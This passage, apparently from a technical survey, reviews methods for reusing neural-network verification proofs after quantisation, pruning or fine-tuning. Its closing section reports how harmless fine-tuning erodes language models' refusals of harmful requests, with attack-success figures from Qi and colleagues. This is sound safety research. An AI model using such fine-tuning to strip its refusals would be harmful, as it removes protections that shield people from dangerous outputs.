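3. **Pruning.** IVAN removes splits that helped little from the old tree, and the verifier starts from the leaves that remain. In the example, the first split had helped little. Removing it leaves three leaves, and all three bounds succeed, so the verifier needs only three computations.

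To judge a split, IVAN looks at how much it improved the bound in the worse of its two cases. If LB(n) is the old bound at node n, and splitting on unit r leads to the nodes n₊ and n₋, the improvement is

$$I(n,r) = \min\big(\mathrm{LB}(n_+) - \mathrm{LB}(n),\; \mathrm{LB}(n_-) - \mathrm{LB}(n)\big).$$

The unit's observed score, H_obs(r), is the average improvement over all the nodes where the verifier split on r. IVAN combines it with H, the score from the verifier's usual rule for choosing units:

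$$H_\Delta(n,r) = \alpha\, H(n,r) + (1-\alpha)\big(H_{\mathrm{obs}}(r) - \theta\big).$$

The setting α controls how much weight the usual rule gets, and θ is the improvement a split must exceed to count as useful. Pruning also uses θ. When IVAN removes a split, it keeps the one of the two subtrees below it whose first bound was closer to the bound before the split.

Pruning relies on guesses about the new network. A wrong guess can slow verification, but it cannot produce a false proof, because the leaves of any specification tree together cover the whole problem and the verifier calculates a new bound for each leaf using the new weights. If a bound fails, the verifier splits that leaf further.

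### How much change the old tree can absorb

Ugare and colleagues also prove a limit within which the old tree works as well for the new network as it did for the old one. Their theorem covers changes to the last layer only. Suppose an update adds a matrix E to that layer's weights, and the Frobenius norm of E (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) is at most δ. If

$$\delta \le \frac{|\mathrm{LB}|}{\|C\|_2\,\cdot\,\eta},$$

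then the old tree proves the property for the new network exactly when it proves it for the old one. The symbols on the right are as follows:

- LB is the lowest value of CᵀY that the verifier's approximation allows for the old network, over all the leaves of the tree. Its distance from zero is the margin by which the proof succeeded or failed.
- ‖C‖₂ is the Euclidean length of C, the list of coefficients that defines the property.
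- η is the greatest Euclidean length that the list of values entering the last layer can have, according to the same approximation.

The argument is short. The update changes the last layer's result by E times its input. That input has length at most η, so the result moves by at most δη, and CᵀY moves by at most ‖C‖₂δη. If this is no more than |LB|, a successful bound cannot fall below zero and a failed one cannot rise above it. (A failed bound could reach exactly zero when the two sides are equal, so that half of the theorem strictly needs a smaller δ.)

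The linear classifier described earlier, with weights (2, −1), shows how conservative the limit is. Take the input (0.6, 0.3) and an attacker who may change each coordinate by up to 0.25. The lowest score in that region is 0.15, the largest input norm is about 1.01, and C is 1, so δ can be at most 0.148. Changing the weights to (4, −3) is an update of norm 2.83, and it breaks the certificate. But the certificate still holds after doubling the weights (norm 2.24) or pruning the second weight (norm 1), even though both updates exceed the limit. An update above the limit may or may not void the old result, so the verifier has to check.

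Even within the limit, the guaranteed saving is modest. A binary tree with k leaves has 2k − 1 nodes, so starting from the leaves avoids just under half of the bound computations. Larger savings must come from reordering and pruning, which the theorem does not cover. The theorem also does not apply to ordinary quantisation, which changes every layer.

### Results for quantised and randomly changed networks

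Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN on quantised networks, whose weights were rounded to 16 or 8 bits. On ACAS Xu, IVAN was 9.5 times faster than the baseline verifier at 16 bits and 3.1 times faster at 8 bits. These figures compare total running times, so the slowest properties affect them most. The geometric mean of the speedups, which is less affected by a few large gains, was 3.8.

For image classifiers, the property was robustness around a given image. The table gives speed relative to the baseline for properties that the baseline could prove or disprove within the time limit.

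| Network | ReLU units | Bits | Reuse only | Reordering only | Full IVAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 512 | 16 | 2.51 | 2.71 | 4.43 |
| | | 8 | 1.07 | 1.64 | 2.02 |
| Digits, convolutional | 9,508 | 16 | 1.62 | 2.15 | 3.09 |
| | | 8 | 1.27 | 1.34 | 1.71 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 4,852 | 16 | 1.02 | 1.57 | 2.52 |
| | | 8 | 1.08 | 1.53 | 1.78 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 6,244 | 16 | 1.43 | 1.51 | 1.87 |
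| | | 8 | 0.75 | 1.62 | 1.53 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 6,756 | 16 | 1.64 | 2.29 | 3.21 |
| | | 8 | 1.15 | 1.13 | 1.25 |

The speedup is smaller at 8 bits for every network, as expected, because coarser rounding changes the weights more. Reuse alone ran at 0.75 times the baseline's speed on the wide network at 8 bits, so starting from the old leaves can be slower than starting afresh. On that network, full IVAN was also slightly slower than reordering alone.

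Most of the time saved comes from a few hard properties. For the fully connected digit network at 16 bits, the baseline settled 86 properties with trees of at most five nodes. These took 19 seconds in total with the baseline and 18 with IVAN. Some of them ran slightly slower with IVAN, because storing the tree takes time and reusing it saves little. The 12 harder properties took 160 seconds with the baseline and 23 with IVAN. One of them fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7, because pruning cut its tree from 345 nodes to 28. Without that property, the speedup for this network would be about 2.7 instead of 4.4. On the CIFAR-10 networks, the baseline settled between one and six hard properties per setting, so those speedups are uncertain too.

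Across all ten settings, IVAN also settled 13 properties that the baseline could not finish in time. It proved within the time limit every property that the baseline did.

In a harsher test, Ugare and colleagues changed every weight at random. With changes of 2%, IVAN was still 1.3 to 2.0 times as fast as the baseline on all five image classifiers. At 5%, it ran at only 0.57 times the baseline's speed on the convolutional digit network. At 10%, it was slower than the baseline on four of the five. After larger changes, the old tree contains splits that no longer suit the network, and the verifier wastes time on them.

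The speedup also depends on the settings α and θ. On the fully connected digit network at 16 bits, reordering alone gave no speedup when θ was zero. Full IVAN was less sensitive to these settings and still ran about 2.5 times faster.

The baselines are now old. For images, the baseline computed bounds with a linear-programming method published between 2017 and 2020 and chose units with a rule from 2021. For ACAS Xu, the baseline was RefineZono, a verifier from 2019. All the experiments ran on a 64-core CPU.

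The speedups also leave out the time to verify the original network. This is reasonable if somebody has already verified it, or if several compressed copies will share one tree. A user who downloads only a quantised copy has no tree to start from unless the publisher provides it.

### DeepInc and old contradictions

Yang, Chi and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, developed a similar tool, DeepInc, for a different kind of verifier. They started from Marabou, which verifies a network by searching for numbers that satisfy a list of constraints describing the input region, the network's equations and a violation of the property. Numbers that satisfy every constraint give a counterexample, and if none exist, the property holds.

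Marabou also splits unstable units into "on" and "off" cases. It closes a case when it finds a contradiction, such as an equation whose left side must be at least 3 while its right side can be at most 2. DeepInc goes back to each closed case and does the following:

1. It keeps the old assumptions about which units are on and off, and puts in the new weights.
2. It uses linear programming to narrow the range of values that the variables can take.
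3. It checks whether a contradiction still follows. If so, the case stays closed. If not, Marabou resumes its search there.

DeepInc can reconstruct the exact equation that produced the old contradiction, but Yang and colleagues found that this seldom helped, since the tighter ranges were usually enough. They left the reconstruction out of the version they tested.

If the original network violated the property, DeepInc first searches the case that contained the old counterexample. It then tries cases that Marabou never had to examine, starting with those closest in the tree to the first case, and searches the closed cases last. In one small example, the original network's output reaches a forbidden value at the input (0.675, 0.05). After a small weight change, DeepInc needs only one step to find a new counterexample at (0.714, 0.204), in the same case as before.

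Yang and colleagues tested five ACAS Xu networks on four safety properties and three robustness properties. They randomly changed either all the weights or a fraction of them, by up to 5%. DeepInc was faster than Marabou in 81% of cases and took half as long in total. The average hides a large difference. Where the property held, DeepInc was only about 1.6 times as fast, but where a counterexample existed it was about 42 times as fast. (The abstract credits the largest gains to properties that hold, which contradicts these results.)

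The old contradictions carried over in about 86% to 89% of closed cases, with no clear decline as the weight changes grew from 0.1% to 5%. But none of the weight changes affected whether a property held, so the experiment doesn't show how DeepInc performs when an update breaks a property, which is the situation re-verification is meant to catch.

### Fixing one property while keeping the others

Yang and colleagues based a repair method on the unchanged verdicts. If changing weights by up to 5% seldom affects a property, a repair that keeps each weight within that limit should leave most other properties intact. They added this limit to ART, an existing method that retrains a network until it provably meets a property, and used DeepInc to check the result.

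They tried to repair five ACAS Xu networks that violated the safety property φ₂, then checked three other safety properties and ten robustness properties for each network. The table shows how many networks the verifier confirmed for each property within the time limit, and the average share of robustness properties that still held. CARE is a repair method that looks for the weights responsible for the fault, and decoupled repair is Sotoudeh and Thakur's method.

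| Method | φ₂ repaired | φ₁ holds | φ₃ holds | φ₄ holds | Robustness properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART, no cap | 5 of 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 68% |
| ART, 5% cap | 3 of 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 76% |
| ART, 3% cap | 2 of 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 74% |
| ART, 1% cap | 0 of 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 70% |
| CARE | 1 of 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 72% |
| Decoupled repair | 2 of 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

A tighter cap makes the repair less likely to succeed. In return, the capped versions keep at most about one more robustness property in ten than ART without a cap. They do no better on the other safety properties and slightly worse on φ₁. For these networks, uncapped ART looks like the better choice unless the extra robustness matters more than the repair.

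### Minimal contradictions in MUC-G4

IVAN and DeepInc both follow the old tree, which can fit the compressed network badly when pruning removes whole units or connections. *MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) saves smaller pieces of the proof instead. When its solver closes a case, it drops the case's assumptions one at a time for as long as the contradiction remains, leaving a minimal unsatisfiable core. For example, if the solver closes a case in which three units are off, but having the first one off is enough for a contradiction, it can dismiss every other case in which that unit is off.

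The solver checks each old core against the compressed network's weights. If the core is still contradictory, the solver skips all the cases that contain it. If not, it searches those cases as usual.

This check is necessary only because the network has changed. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses contradictions across related questions about the same network, such as whether it is robust at several perturbation sizes. A contradiction found for one question also holds for any narrower one, so the verifier can apply it without checking. Even so, the largest speedup was 1.9x, measured in Marabou.

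Li and Li quantised all 45 ACAS Xu networks and tested two safety properties. In 94% of the problems they analysed, at least 95% of the old cores were still contradictory, and in the rest at least 90% were. The average speedup was 14.1-fold, and MUC-G4 settled 34% of the problems that had previously timed out. It was slightly slower on some problems, mostly ones with a counterexample.

Pruning preserved less of the proof. Li and Li removed 20% of the connections from eight small digit networks and tested four pictures on each with ε = 0.1. At least 80% of the cores survived in 47% of the problems, but fewer than 20% survived in 17% of them. These percentages fit a total of 36 problems better than the 32 implied by eight networks and four pictures. The average speedup was 9.2×, though MUC-G4 was much slower than verifying from scratch on three problems.

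These speedups are not comparable with IVAN's, because Li and Li measured them against their own plain solver, which they wrote to isolate the effect of reusing cores. They concede that its overall performance may be unsatisfactory, and attribute this largely to the conventional linear-programming solver it uses. Even with a 14-fold speedup over a slow solver, the method may still be slower than a good verifier that starts from scratch.

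### Searching first where a counterexample is likely

If compression has broken the property, a verifier can stop as soon as it finds one real counterexample, so the order in which it checks the old leaves affects how long verification takes. IVAN's tree records which leaves to check but doesn't rank them. *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds a ranking in a tool called Olive.

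Olive uses the depth and bound of each leaf in the old tree to decide where to search first. A leaf far from the root has few units left to approximate, so a violation that appears there is more likely to be real. A leaf with a low bound came closer to violating the property in the original network. The greedy version of Olive checks the deepest leaves first, breaking ties by lowest bound. This ranking may be unreliable if the compressed network differs a lot from the original, so the balanced version also spends some time on leaves that look less promising. It uses a rule that a gambler could use to divide money among slot machines with unknown payouts.

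Zhang and colleagues tested both versions on 1,445 problems from five networks, compressed in 15 ways. For each picture, they adjusted ε until the original proof needed a sizeable tree, usually 100 to 500 nodes. This excluded easy problems, where reusing a tree saves nothing. They didn't quantise the CIFAR-10 networks, because they expected this to change the networks' behaviour too much, and they pruned at most 3% of those networks' weights.

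The table compares each verifier with plain branch and bound. The first column gives the range of average speedups over the 15 compressed networks. The second counts the problems that the verifier settled within 1,000 seconds and plain branch and bound did not.

| Verifier | Starts from the old tree | Average speedup | Additional problems settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou | No | 0.83–1.28 | 0 |
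| αβ-CROWN | No | 0.98–2.28 | 3 |
| IVAN | Yes | 1.59–3.59 | 105 |
| Olive, greedy | Yes | 1.75–34.9 | 78 |
| Olive, balanced | Yes | 1.73–36.0 | 85 |

Olive had a higher average speedup than IVAN on 14 of the 15 networks. Nearly all of this advantage came from problems with a counterexample. Where the property held, Olive and IVAN took about the same time, since both had to check every leaf. IVAN solved more of the problems that plain branch and bound had failed to solve, which Zhang and colleagues do not emphasise. The totals are slightly uncertain because two networks have identical results for all three tools that reuse the tree, probably because of a copying error.

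Olive would be most useful to a developer who expects compression to have broken some properties. IVAN seems at least as good as Olive for confirming that properties still hold.

### Comparison with GPU verifiers

The published tests of IVAN, DeepInc and MUC-G4 compare them with verifiers running on CPUs. Zhang and colleagues included αβ-CROWN, a leading verifier designed for GPUs, but the machine they describe has 60 virtual CPU cores and no GPU. On that machine, αβ-CROWN was barely faster than plain branch and bound on most of the networks. It would presumably be much faster on a GPU, so these results do not show that reusing an old proof beats a current verifier on its usual hardware.

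IVAN might also save less time on a GPU. It saves time by calculating fewer bounds, and each bound in its image tests required solving a linear program. A GPU verifier uses bounds that take less computation and calculates many of them at once. Cutting a tree from 345 nodes to 28 would then save little time, because the GPU could process the larger tree in a few batches. A better starting tree could still save a lot of time on problems with many thousands of cases.

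Yang and colleagues also point out that an old proof saves little work for some verifiers, which calculate bounds for the whole network once and never split the problem. That calculation is all the work these verifiers do, and they have to repeat it for the new weights.

αβ-CROWN also uses branch and bound, so a developer could in principle combine the two approaches by giving it an old tree to start from. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) treats it as an open question how to use techniques designed for verification from scratch in incremental verification.

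## When earlier certificates can be reused and when reuse fails

IVAN and similar tools reuse a record of how a verifier split a problem into cases. A certificate from randomized smoothing comes from sampling, so it has no such record. A tester can still reuse the certificate for a modified network by showing that the old and new networks rarely give different predictions.

### Counting disagreements under noise

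A smoothing certificate depends on p, the share of noisy copies of an input that get the majority answer. Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, bound how far p can fall when the weights change. Their method, IRS, works as follows:

1. While certifying the original network, save the lower bound on p, the answer for each noisy copy, and the random seeds that generated the noise.
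2. Run the modified network on some of the same noisy copies and count how often its answer differs from the saved one.
3. Use the count to compute ζ, an upper confidence bound on the probability that the two networks disagree.
4. Subtract ζ from the old bound. If p − ζ is above one half, the modified network's certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p − ζ).

The subtraction is valid because whenever the modified network fails to output the majority answer on a noisy copy, either the original network also failed to output it or the two networks' outputs differ on that copy.

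Suppose σ is 0.5 and the original network's lower bound on p is 0.9, which gives a radius of 0.64. The modified network disagrees with the original on 3 of 1,000 noisy copies. At 99.9% confidence, ζ is 0.013, so the new bound on p is 0.887 and the radius is 0.61. If the tester instead started from scratch with 1,000 copies and 900 of them got the majority answer, the bound on p would be about 0.87 and the radius 0.56.

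IRS does better here because estimating the probability of a rare event takes fewer samples. Ugare and colleagues calculate that estimating a proportion of 0.5 takes 5.2 times as many samples as estimating one of 0.05 with the same precision. This advantage disappears when p is close to 1, so IRS certifies the modified network directly when p is above a threshold of 0.99 or 0.995.

The speedup compares how long IRS and ordinary certification took to reach the same average certified radius over 500 test images. The table gives average speedups for networks with 16-bit weights and for networks with 5%, 10% or 20% of their weights pruned.

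| Network | σ | 16-bit | 5% pruned | 10% pruned | 20% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 1.42 | 1.35 | 1.24 | 1.04 |
| | 0.5 | 1.97 | 1.83 | 1.60 | 1.23 |
| | 1.0 | 3.02 | 2.70 | 2.25 | 1.63 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.19 | 1.04 | 0.87 |
| | 1.0 | 1.43 | 1.36 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| | 2.0 | 2.04 | 1.87 | 1.54 | 1.01 |

These tests used 10,000 noisy copies for the original network and at most 1,000 for the modified one. With ten times as many copies, IRS certified an 8-bit ResNet-110 at σ = 1.0 in 0.71 hours instead of 2.91, a 4.1-fold speedup. For an 8-bit ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the time fell only from 53.9 hours to 40.6.

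The speedup grows with σ because heavier noise moves p further from 1. It shrinks with pruning because the networks disagree more often. Pruning 20% of the ImageNet network's weights raised the average ζ to between 0.07 and 0.09. At ζ = 0.08, a picture whose old bound on p was below 0.58 gets no certificate from the subtraction, however small its true loss of robustness. (Ugare and colleagues give 0.99 as the lowest speedup for pruned networks, but their own table goes down to 0.87.)

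Since IRS always subtracts something, its radius can never exceed the original network's. A tester who can run many samples should therefore repeat ordinary certification from scratch. In a test with a smaller CIFAR-10 network, IRS was better as long as the new run used no more than about 70% as many noisy copies as the original certification. At 75%, ordinary certification reached a larger average radius than IRS could.

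The saved information took less than two megabytes in the largest test, so a publisher could easily distribute it with a network's weights. The argument doesn't depend on how the classifier was trained, so it should also work for a denoiser and classifier together, though Ugare and colleagues tested only classifiers trained on noise.

### Proof templates

Verifiers that calculate bounds layer by layer offer another way to reuse work. The verifier starts with a region of inputs and computes, after each layer, a region that contains every set of values that layer's neurons could take. A proof template is a region at an intermediate layer from which the verifier has already proved that the rest of the network gives the right answer. In practice, it is a box with lower and upper limits for each neuron.

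For a new question about the same picture, the verifier first computes regions up to the template's layer. If the region at that layer lies inside the template, the proof is complete and the verifier skips the remaining layers. Otherwise, it continues as usual.

To build a template, the verifier first finds the largest ℓ∞ perturbation size for which it can prove the picture safe. It then widens the resulting region at the chosen layer for as long as the proof still succeeds, because a wider template can contain more regions.

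*Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) extended templates to quantised and pruned networks. Its tool, FANC, made the DeepZ verifier up to 4.1 times faster when checking robustness to altered patches, small sets of altered pixels, rotation and brightening.

A template's proof covers only the layers after it. If an update changes only earlier layers, the template remains valid, and the verifier only has to check whether the new regions still fit inside it. Quantisation normally changes every layer, so the verifier has to prove the template again, but it can reuse that proof for hundreds of verification queries. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* gives related conditions under which a developer needs to analyse only a small part of a modified network, and tests them on a one-tenth-scale model vehicle.

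### When a template saves time

Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, give a formula for the speedup. Suppose a network has L layers, each taking time ν to process, and a tester has r questions and m templates at layer k. Then

$$S = \left(1 + \lambda\frac{m}{r} + \frac{\eta m}{L\nu} - \rho\,\frac{L-k}{L}\right)^{-1}.$$

Here λ is the time needed to build a template, measured in full verifier runs, and η is the time needed to compare a region with one template. The match rate ρ is the share of questions whose region lies inside a template. The two terms with plus signs are the overhead, and the last term is the work that matches save.

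For a network with seven layers, templates at layer 2 and a total overhead of 5%, a match saves five sevenths of the work. With a match rate of 85%, the speedup is 1/(1.05 − 0.607), or about 2.3. With no matches, the speedup is 1/1.05, or about 0.95, so the templates slow verification down. The savings equal the overhead at a match rate of about 7%.

Matches are more common in later layers, but each one saves less time. With the same overhead, a template at layer 6 needs a match rate of 35% to break even, and the speedup would be only 1.1 even if every question matched.

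### Why match rates vary

A neuron that is unstable in a region is also unstable in any template that contains the region, because the template's limits are at least as wide. A template that covers many questions therefore has to include every neuron that is unstable in any of them. If 20 questions share the same ten unstable neurons, the template needs only those ten, but if each question has a different ten, it needs 200. Every unstable neuron loosens the verifier's bounds, so a template with too many of them can no longer prove anything.

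Das and colleagues measured this overlap as the share of neurons that are stable in at least a given fraction of the questions. They used small networks, with seven layers of 200 neurons each, for digits and CIFAR-10. In most cases, the share fell quickly in the first layer as they raised the required fraction, and few questions matched a template there. Later layers had more overlap and more matches.

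CIFAR-10 networks from standard or adversarial training were an exception. Templates seldom matched, even though many neurons in the early layers were stable across most questions. A match requires every neuron's range to fit inside the template, so having the same stable neurons is not enough.

### Match and proof rates by training method

In their main tests, Das and colleagues asked whether an attacker could change a classifier's answer by altering any three pixels. A digit picture has 784 pixels, so there are about 80 million sets of three. Two existing tools, Calzone and CoverD, need fewer checks because they test larger sets, and a proof for a set of 50 pixels covers every group of three within it. The researchers used up to 75,000 of these larger sets for each of ten pictures per network.

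The paper compared its tool, FastCert, with a fixed policy from earlier work that uses one template at each of layers 2 and 3. For each picture, FastCert tries one, two or four templates at each suitable layer on 200 sample questions. It keeps a layer only if that layer's match rate is above the break-even rate. If no layer passes, it runs the verifier without templates.

The table shows results for DeepZ with questions from Calzone. Each pair of figures gives the fixed policy first and FastCert second. CPD is certified training against altered patches, and its results here are for the larger of two fully connected networks. CURE is certified training for several norms at once.

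| Dataset | Training | Questions proved | Match rate | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | CPD | 88.4% | 87.0% / 98.6% | 1.91 / 2.10 |
| Digits | CURE | 44.5% | 43.7% / 85.3% | 1.12 / 1.24 |
| Digits | Adversarial (PGD) | 92.6% | 0.5% / 88.7% | 0.91 / 1.17 |
| Digits | Standard | 96.5% | 56.0% / 90.2% | 1.21 / 1.34 |
| CIFAR-10 | CPD | 95.2% | 46.3% / 68.4% | 1.31 / 1.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | CURE | 94.8% | 3.5% / 31.5% | 0.94 / 1.02 |
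| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial (PGD) | 58.1% | 0.0% / 10.2% | 0.92 / 1.05 |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 54.3% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.90 / 0.99 |

Any question that matches a template is proved, so the match rate should not exceed the share of questions proved. It does in some rows, most clearly for CURE on digits, so the two columns presumably have different denominators. If the 85% match rate for that network counts only proved questions, templates settled about 38% of all its questions.

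Templates matched nothing on the CIFAR-10 network with standard training. The fixed policy slowed verification to 0.87 to 0.91 times its normal speed, depending on the verifier and the source of the questions. FastCert detected the problem and ran at 0.99 to 1.00 times the normal speed. This is the most discouraging result for someone who downloads a model, because most public image models have had standard training and their usual tasks are much closer to CIFAR-10 than to handwritten digits.

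Templates worked fairly well with DeepZ even on the digit network with standard training, but they matched nothing on that network with Box, a simpler verifier that keeps only a separate range for each neuron. On the adversarially trained digit network, FastCert raised the match rate from almost zero to 89%, but the speedup was only 1.17x, probably because most matches came in later layers.

FastCert was faster than the fixed policy in 46 of the 48 combinations of network, verifier and question source, and 1.13 times as fast on average overall. Most of its benefit comes from avoiding wasted effort. Where templates did not help, FastCert slowed verification by an average of 1.6%, compared with 10.1% for the fixed policy.

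All the questions in this study concerned networks whose weights stayed the same, so the study gives no match rates for modified networks. A network whose templates match nothing before an update will probably gain little from them afterwards, but Das and colleagues did not test this. For a network whose templates do match, sampling 200 questions after the update, as FastCert does, would show whether the templates still help.

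### Bounding the difference between two networks

Differential verification bounds how far the new network's outputs can be from the old network's. If the difference is small enough, a proof about the old network can also hold for the new one. Suppose a verifier has proved that the correct class beats every other class by at least 0.3 throughout a region, and that no output differs between the two networks by more than 0.1 there. The correct class can lose at most 0.1 and a rival can gain at most 0.1, so the correct class still leads by at least 0.1. In general, the old margin has to be more than twice the largest difference, so a published proof needs to include the margin as well as the verdict.

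Bounding each network separately gives loose bounds on the difference between their outputs. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) illustrates this with the functions 2.1x and 2x for x between −1 and 1. Their outputs lie between −2.1 and 2.1 and between −2 and 2. Subtracting these ranges gives a difference between −4.1 and 4.1, because it ignores that both functions receive the same x. The true difference is 0.1x, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1.

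ReluDiff avoids this by following the difference through both networks layer by layer. If the networks have weights W₁ and W₂ in some layer, and the values entering it are x₁ and x₂, then

$$W_1x_1 - W_2x_2 = W_1(x_1 - x_2) + (W_1 - W_2)\,x_2.$$

The first term on the right is the difference carried over from earlier layers, and the second is the new difference that this layer's weights introduce. A ReLU never widens the gap between two numbers, so the verifier can often keep a tight bound even when a neuron is unstable. If the final bound is still too loose, ReluDiff splits the input region where a split should tighten the bound most.

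Paulsen and colleagues first tested ReluDiff on a network and an identical copy. It proved in under a second that the outputs were the same, while one existing verifier ran for hours without succeeding and another could not prove it. They then cut the weights of 49 networks from 32 bits to 16 and tried to prove 842 bounds on how much the outputs changed. ReluDiff proved 745, and no other tool proved more than 413. On the largest digit network, ReluDiff proved only 22 of 100 bounds when every pixel could change by up to three brightness levels.

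This compression was mild. The ACAS Xu proofs also allowed each score to differ by up to 0.05, where scores range from −0.5 to 0.5. The advisory is therefore certain to stay the same only if the best score is more than 0.1 ahead of the next.

### Proving that the answers agree

In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) therefore also look at whether two networks give the same top answer. Their tool, VeryDiff, uses zonotopes, which describe each neuron's value as a centre plus multiples of unknowns between −1 and 1. Neurons share these unknowns, so a zonotope captures how their values vary together. VeryDiff computes one zonotope for each network and a third for their difference.

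Tracking the difference between the old and new networks made it easier to prove that their outputs stay close, but it slowed down proofs that their top answers agree. Where the old network's two best scores are tied, even a tiny difference could change the answer, so a bound on the difference cannot prove agreement. Pruning nearly always changes some answers, and the two networks usually don't agree on every input in a large region.

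Teuber and colleagues propose requiring agreement only where the old network is confident. If it gives a class a probability of at least δ, with δ at least one half, then that class's score leads every other by at least

$$\ln\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

For δ = 0.9, the lead is at least ln 9, or about 2.2. The new network must then give the same answer if every score differs by less than about 1.1. For δ = 0.99, each score can differ by nearly 2.3. A higher δ makes the proof easier, but the guarantee covers fewer inputs.

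They compared VeryDiff with αβ-CROWN on pruned networks, some of them trained further after pruning. The first two rows below are about the size of the output difference, and the third is about agreement on confident answers. The particle networks classify jets (sprays of particles) at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where classifiers have to be very fast. The last column covers problems that both tools settled.

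| Networks | Proved, VeryDiff | Proved, αβ-CROWN | Median speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 150 | 121 | 15 |
| Digits | 352 | 175 | 517 |
| Particle jets | 77 | 18 | 325 |

Teuber and colleagues warn that the speedup on the digit networks may be exaggerated, because αβ-CROWN spent 80% of its time refining bounds on individual neurons. αβ-CROWN also found more counterexamples on these networks, 110 to VeryDiff's 62. A developer who suspects that pruning has broken something may do better to try an attack or a general verifier first.

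Larger weight changes weaken the method, since the difference between the two networks grows at every layer. Also, if the old network is confidently wrong about an input, a proof of agreement only shows that the pruned network makes the same mistake. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, a follow-up from 2026, applies the technique to a robustness property of a single network.

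### Limiting updates so that old calculations still apply

A developer can also plan for re-verification when fine-tuning. In *Sparse Transfer Learning Accelerates and Enhances Certified Robustness*, presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2025, Li, Chen and colleagues adapt a pretrained network to a new task by changing only a small share of its weights. They certify the result by randomized smoothing, using about 1,000 noisy copies of each picture. The new task has different answers, so the old certificates don't apply, but the method reuses the pretrained network's saved layer outputs for the same noisy copies.

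For each layer, the method computes the effect of the changed weights and adds it to the saved output. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.25. "Scattered" updates can change any weight, while "whole-channel" updates change all the weights in a channel or none. The last column shows results with two added training techniques. One lets the choice of weights change during training, and the other penalises changes in the range of values each neuron can take.

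| Weights updated | Pattern | Time saved | Certified accuracy | With both techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Scattered | 77.6% | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| 1% | Whole-channel | 92.1% | 53.4% | 57.0% |
| 8% | Scattered | 29.1% | 59.1% | 61.2% |
| 8% | Whole-channel | 72.8% | 57.6% | 60.6% |
| 100% | All weights | 0% | 61.2% | 62.2% |

Updating 8% of the weights by whole channels looks like a good compromise, since it saves nearly three quarters of the time and costs 1.6 points of certified accuracy. But there may be a problem with the calculation. If W is a layer's old weight matrix, ΔW the update, and x and x′ the old and new values entering the layer, the correct output is

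$$(W + \Delta W)\,x' = Wx + \Delta W\,x' + W(x' - x).$$

When a layer's weights change from W to W + ΔW and its input changes from x to x′, its new output is Wx + ΔW x′ + W(x′ − x). The first term is the saved output, and the second is quick to compute because most of ΔW is zero. The third is the effect of changes in earlier layers, and it generally needs a full multiplication by W. Li and colleagues describe adding only the second term to the saved output.

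A two-layer network with one weight per layer shows what this would leave out. With weights 2 and 3 and an input of 1, the saved outputs are 2 and 6. If fine-tuning changes the first weight to 2.1, the true final output is 6.3. The described calculation correctly gives 2.1 after the first layer but leaves the final output at 6, because the second weight has not changed. If the experiments used this shortcut, the certificates apply to an approximation of the fine-tuned network, not the network itself. Including the missing term would make the result exact but would probably use up much of the time saved.

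The method also needs the same images in both tasks, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Someone adapting a downloaded model to their own photographs has no saved outputs for those photographs, and would first have to run the original network on every noisy copy.

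## Language-model safety taught during pretraining or added afterwards

Updating a language model's weights can also weaken its refusals of harmful requests. No certificate exists for this behaviour, so developers can only retest the model after an update. Several groups have tried to make refusals last longer by teaching them during pretraining, and one group has tried to make them equally durable in a model that is already trained.

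A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by giving every possible next token a probability. During pretraining it learns these probabilities from billions or trillions of tokens, mostly web text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions. The safety part of post-training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Developers fine-tune it on such requests paired with refusals, and often also train it to prefer the better of two answers.

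The usual measure of safety is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that a model complies with. The requests come from public lists, and a second model normally judges the answers. Despite the word "attack", most of the tests below use plain, undisguised requests.

A low ASR is much weaker evidence than a certificate of robustness, which covers every input within a distance ε of a given one. The ASR covers only the requests on the list, and a model that refuses all 100 requests on a list might still comply with 3% of similar ones. Requests also have no obvious ε, since changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewording can preserve it. The threat in the studies below also differs from that in the image studies, because the model's weights change while the requests stay the same.

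### Erosion by harmless fine-tuning

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two assistants on Alpaca and Dolly, which are general-purpose instruction datasets. They then sent each model 330 harmful requests from 11 categories, and GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers with the worst rating, before and after one pass through the data.

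| Model | Dataset | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Qi and colleagues suggest that the models forget their safety training, or that learning to be more helpful conflicts with it. For Llama-2, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage to safety, but more passes through the data did not always increase the damage.

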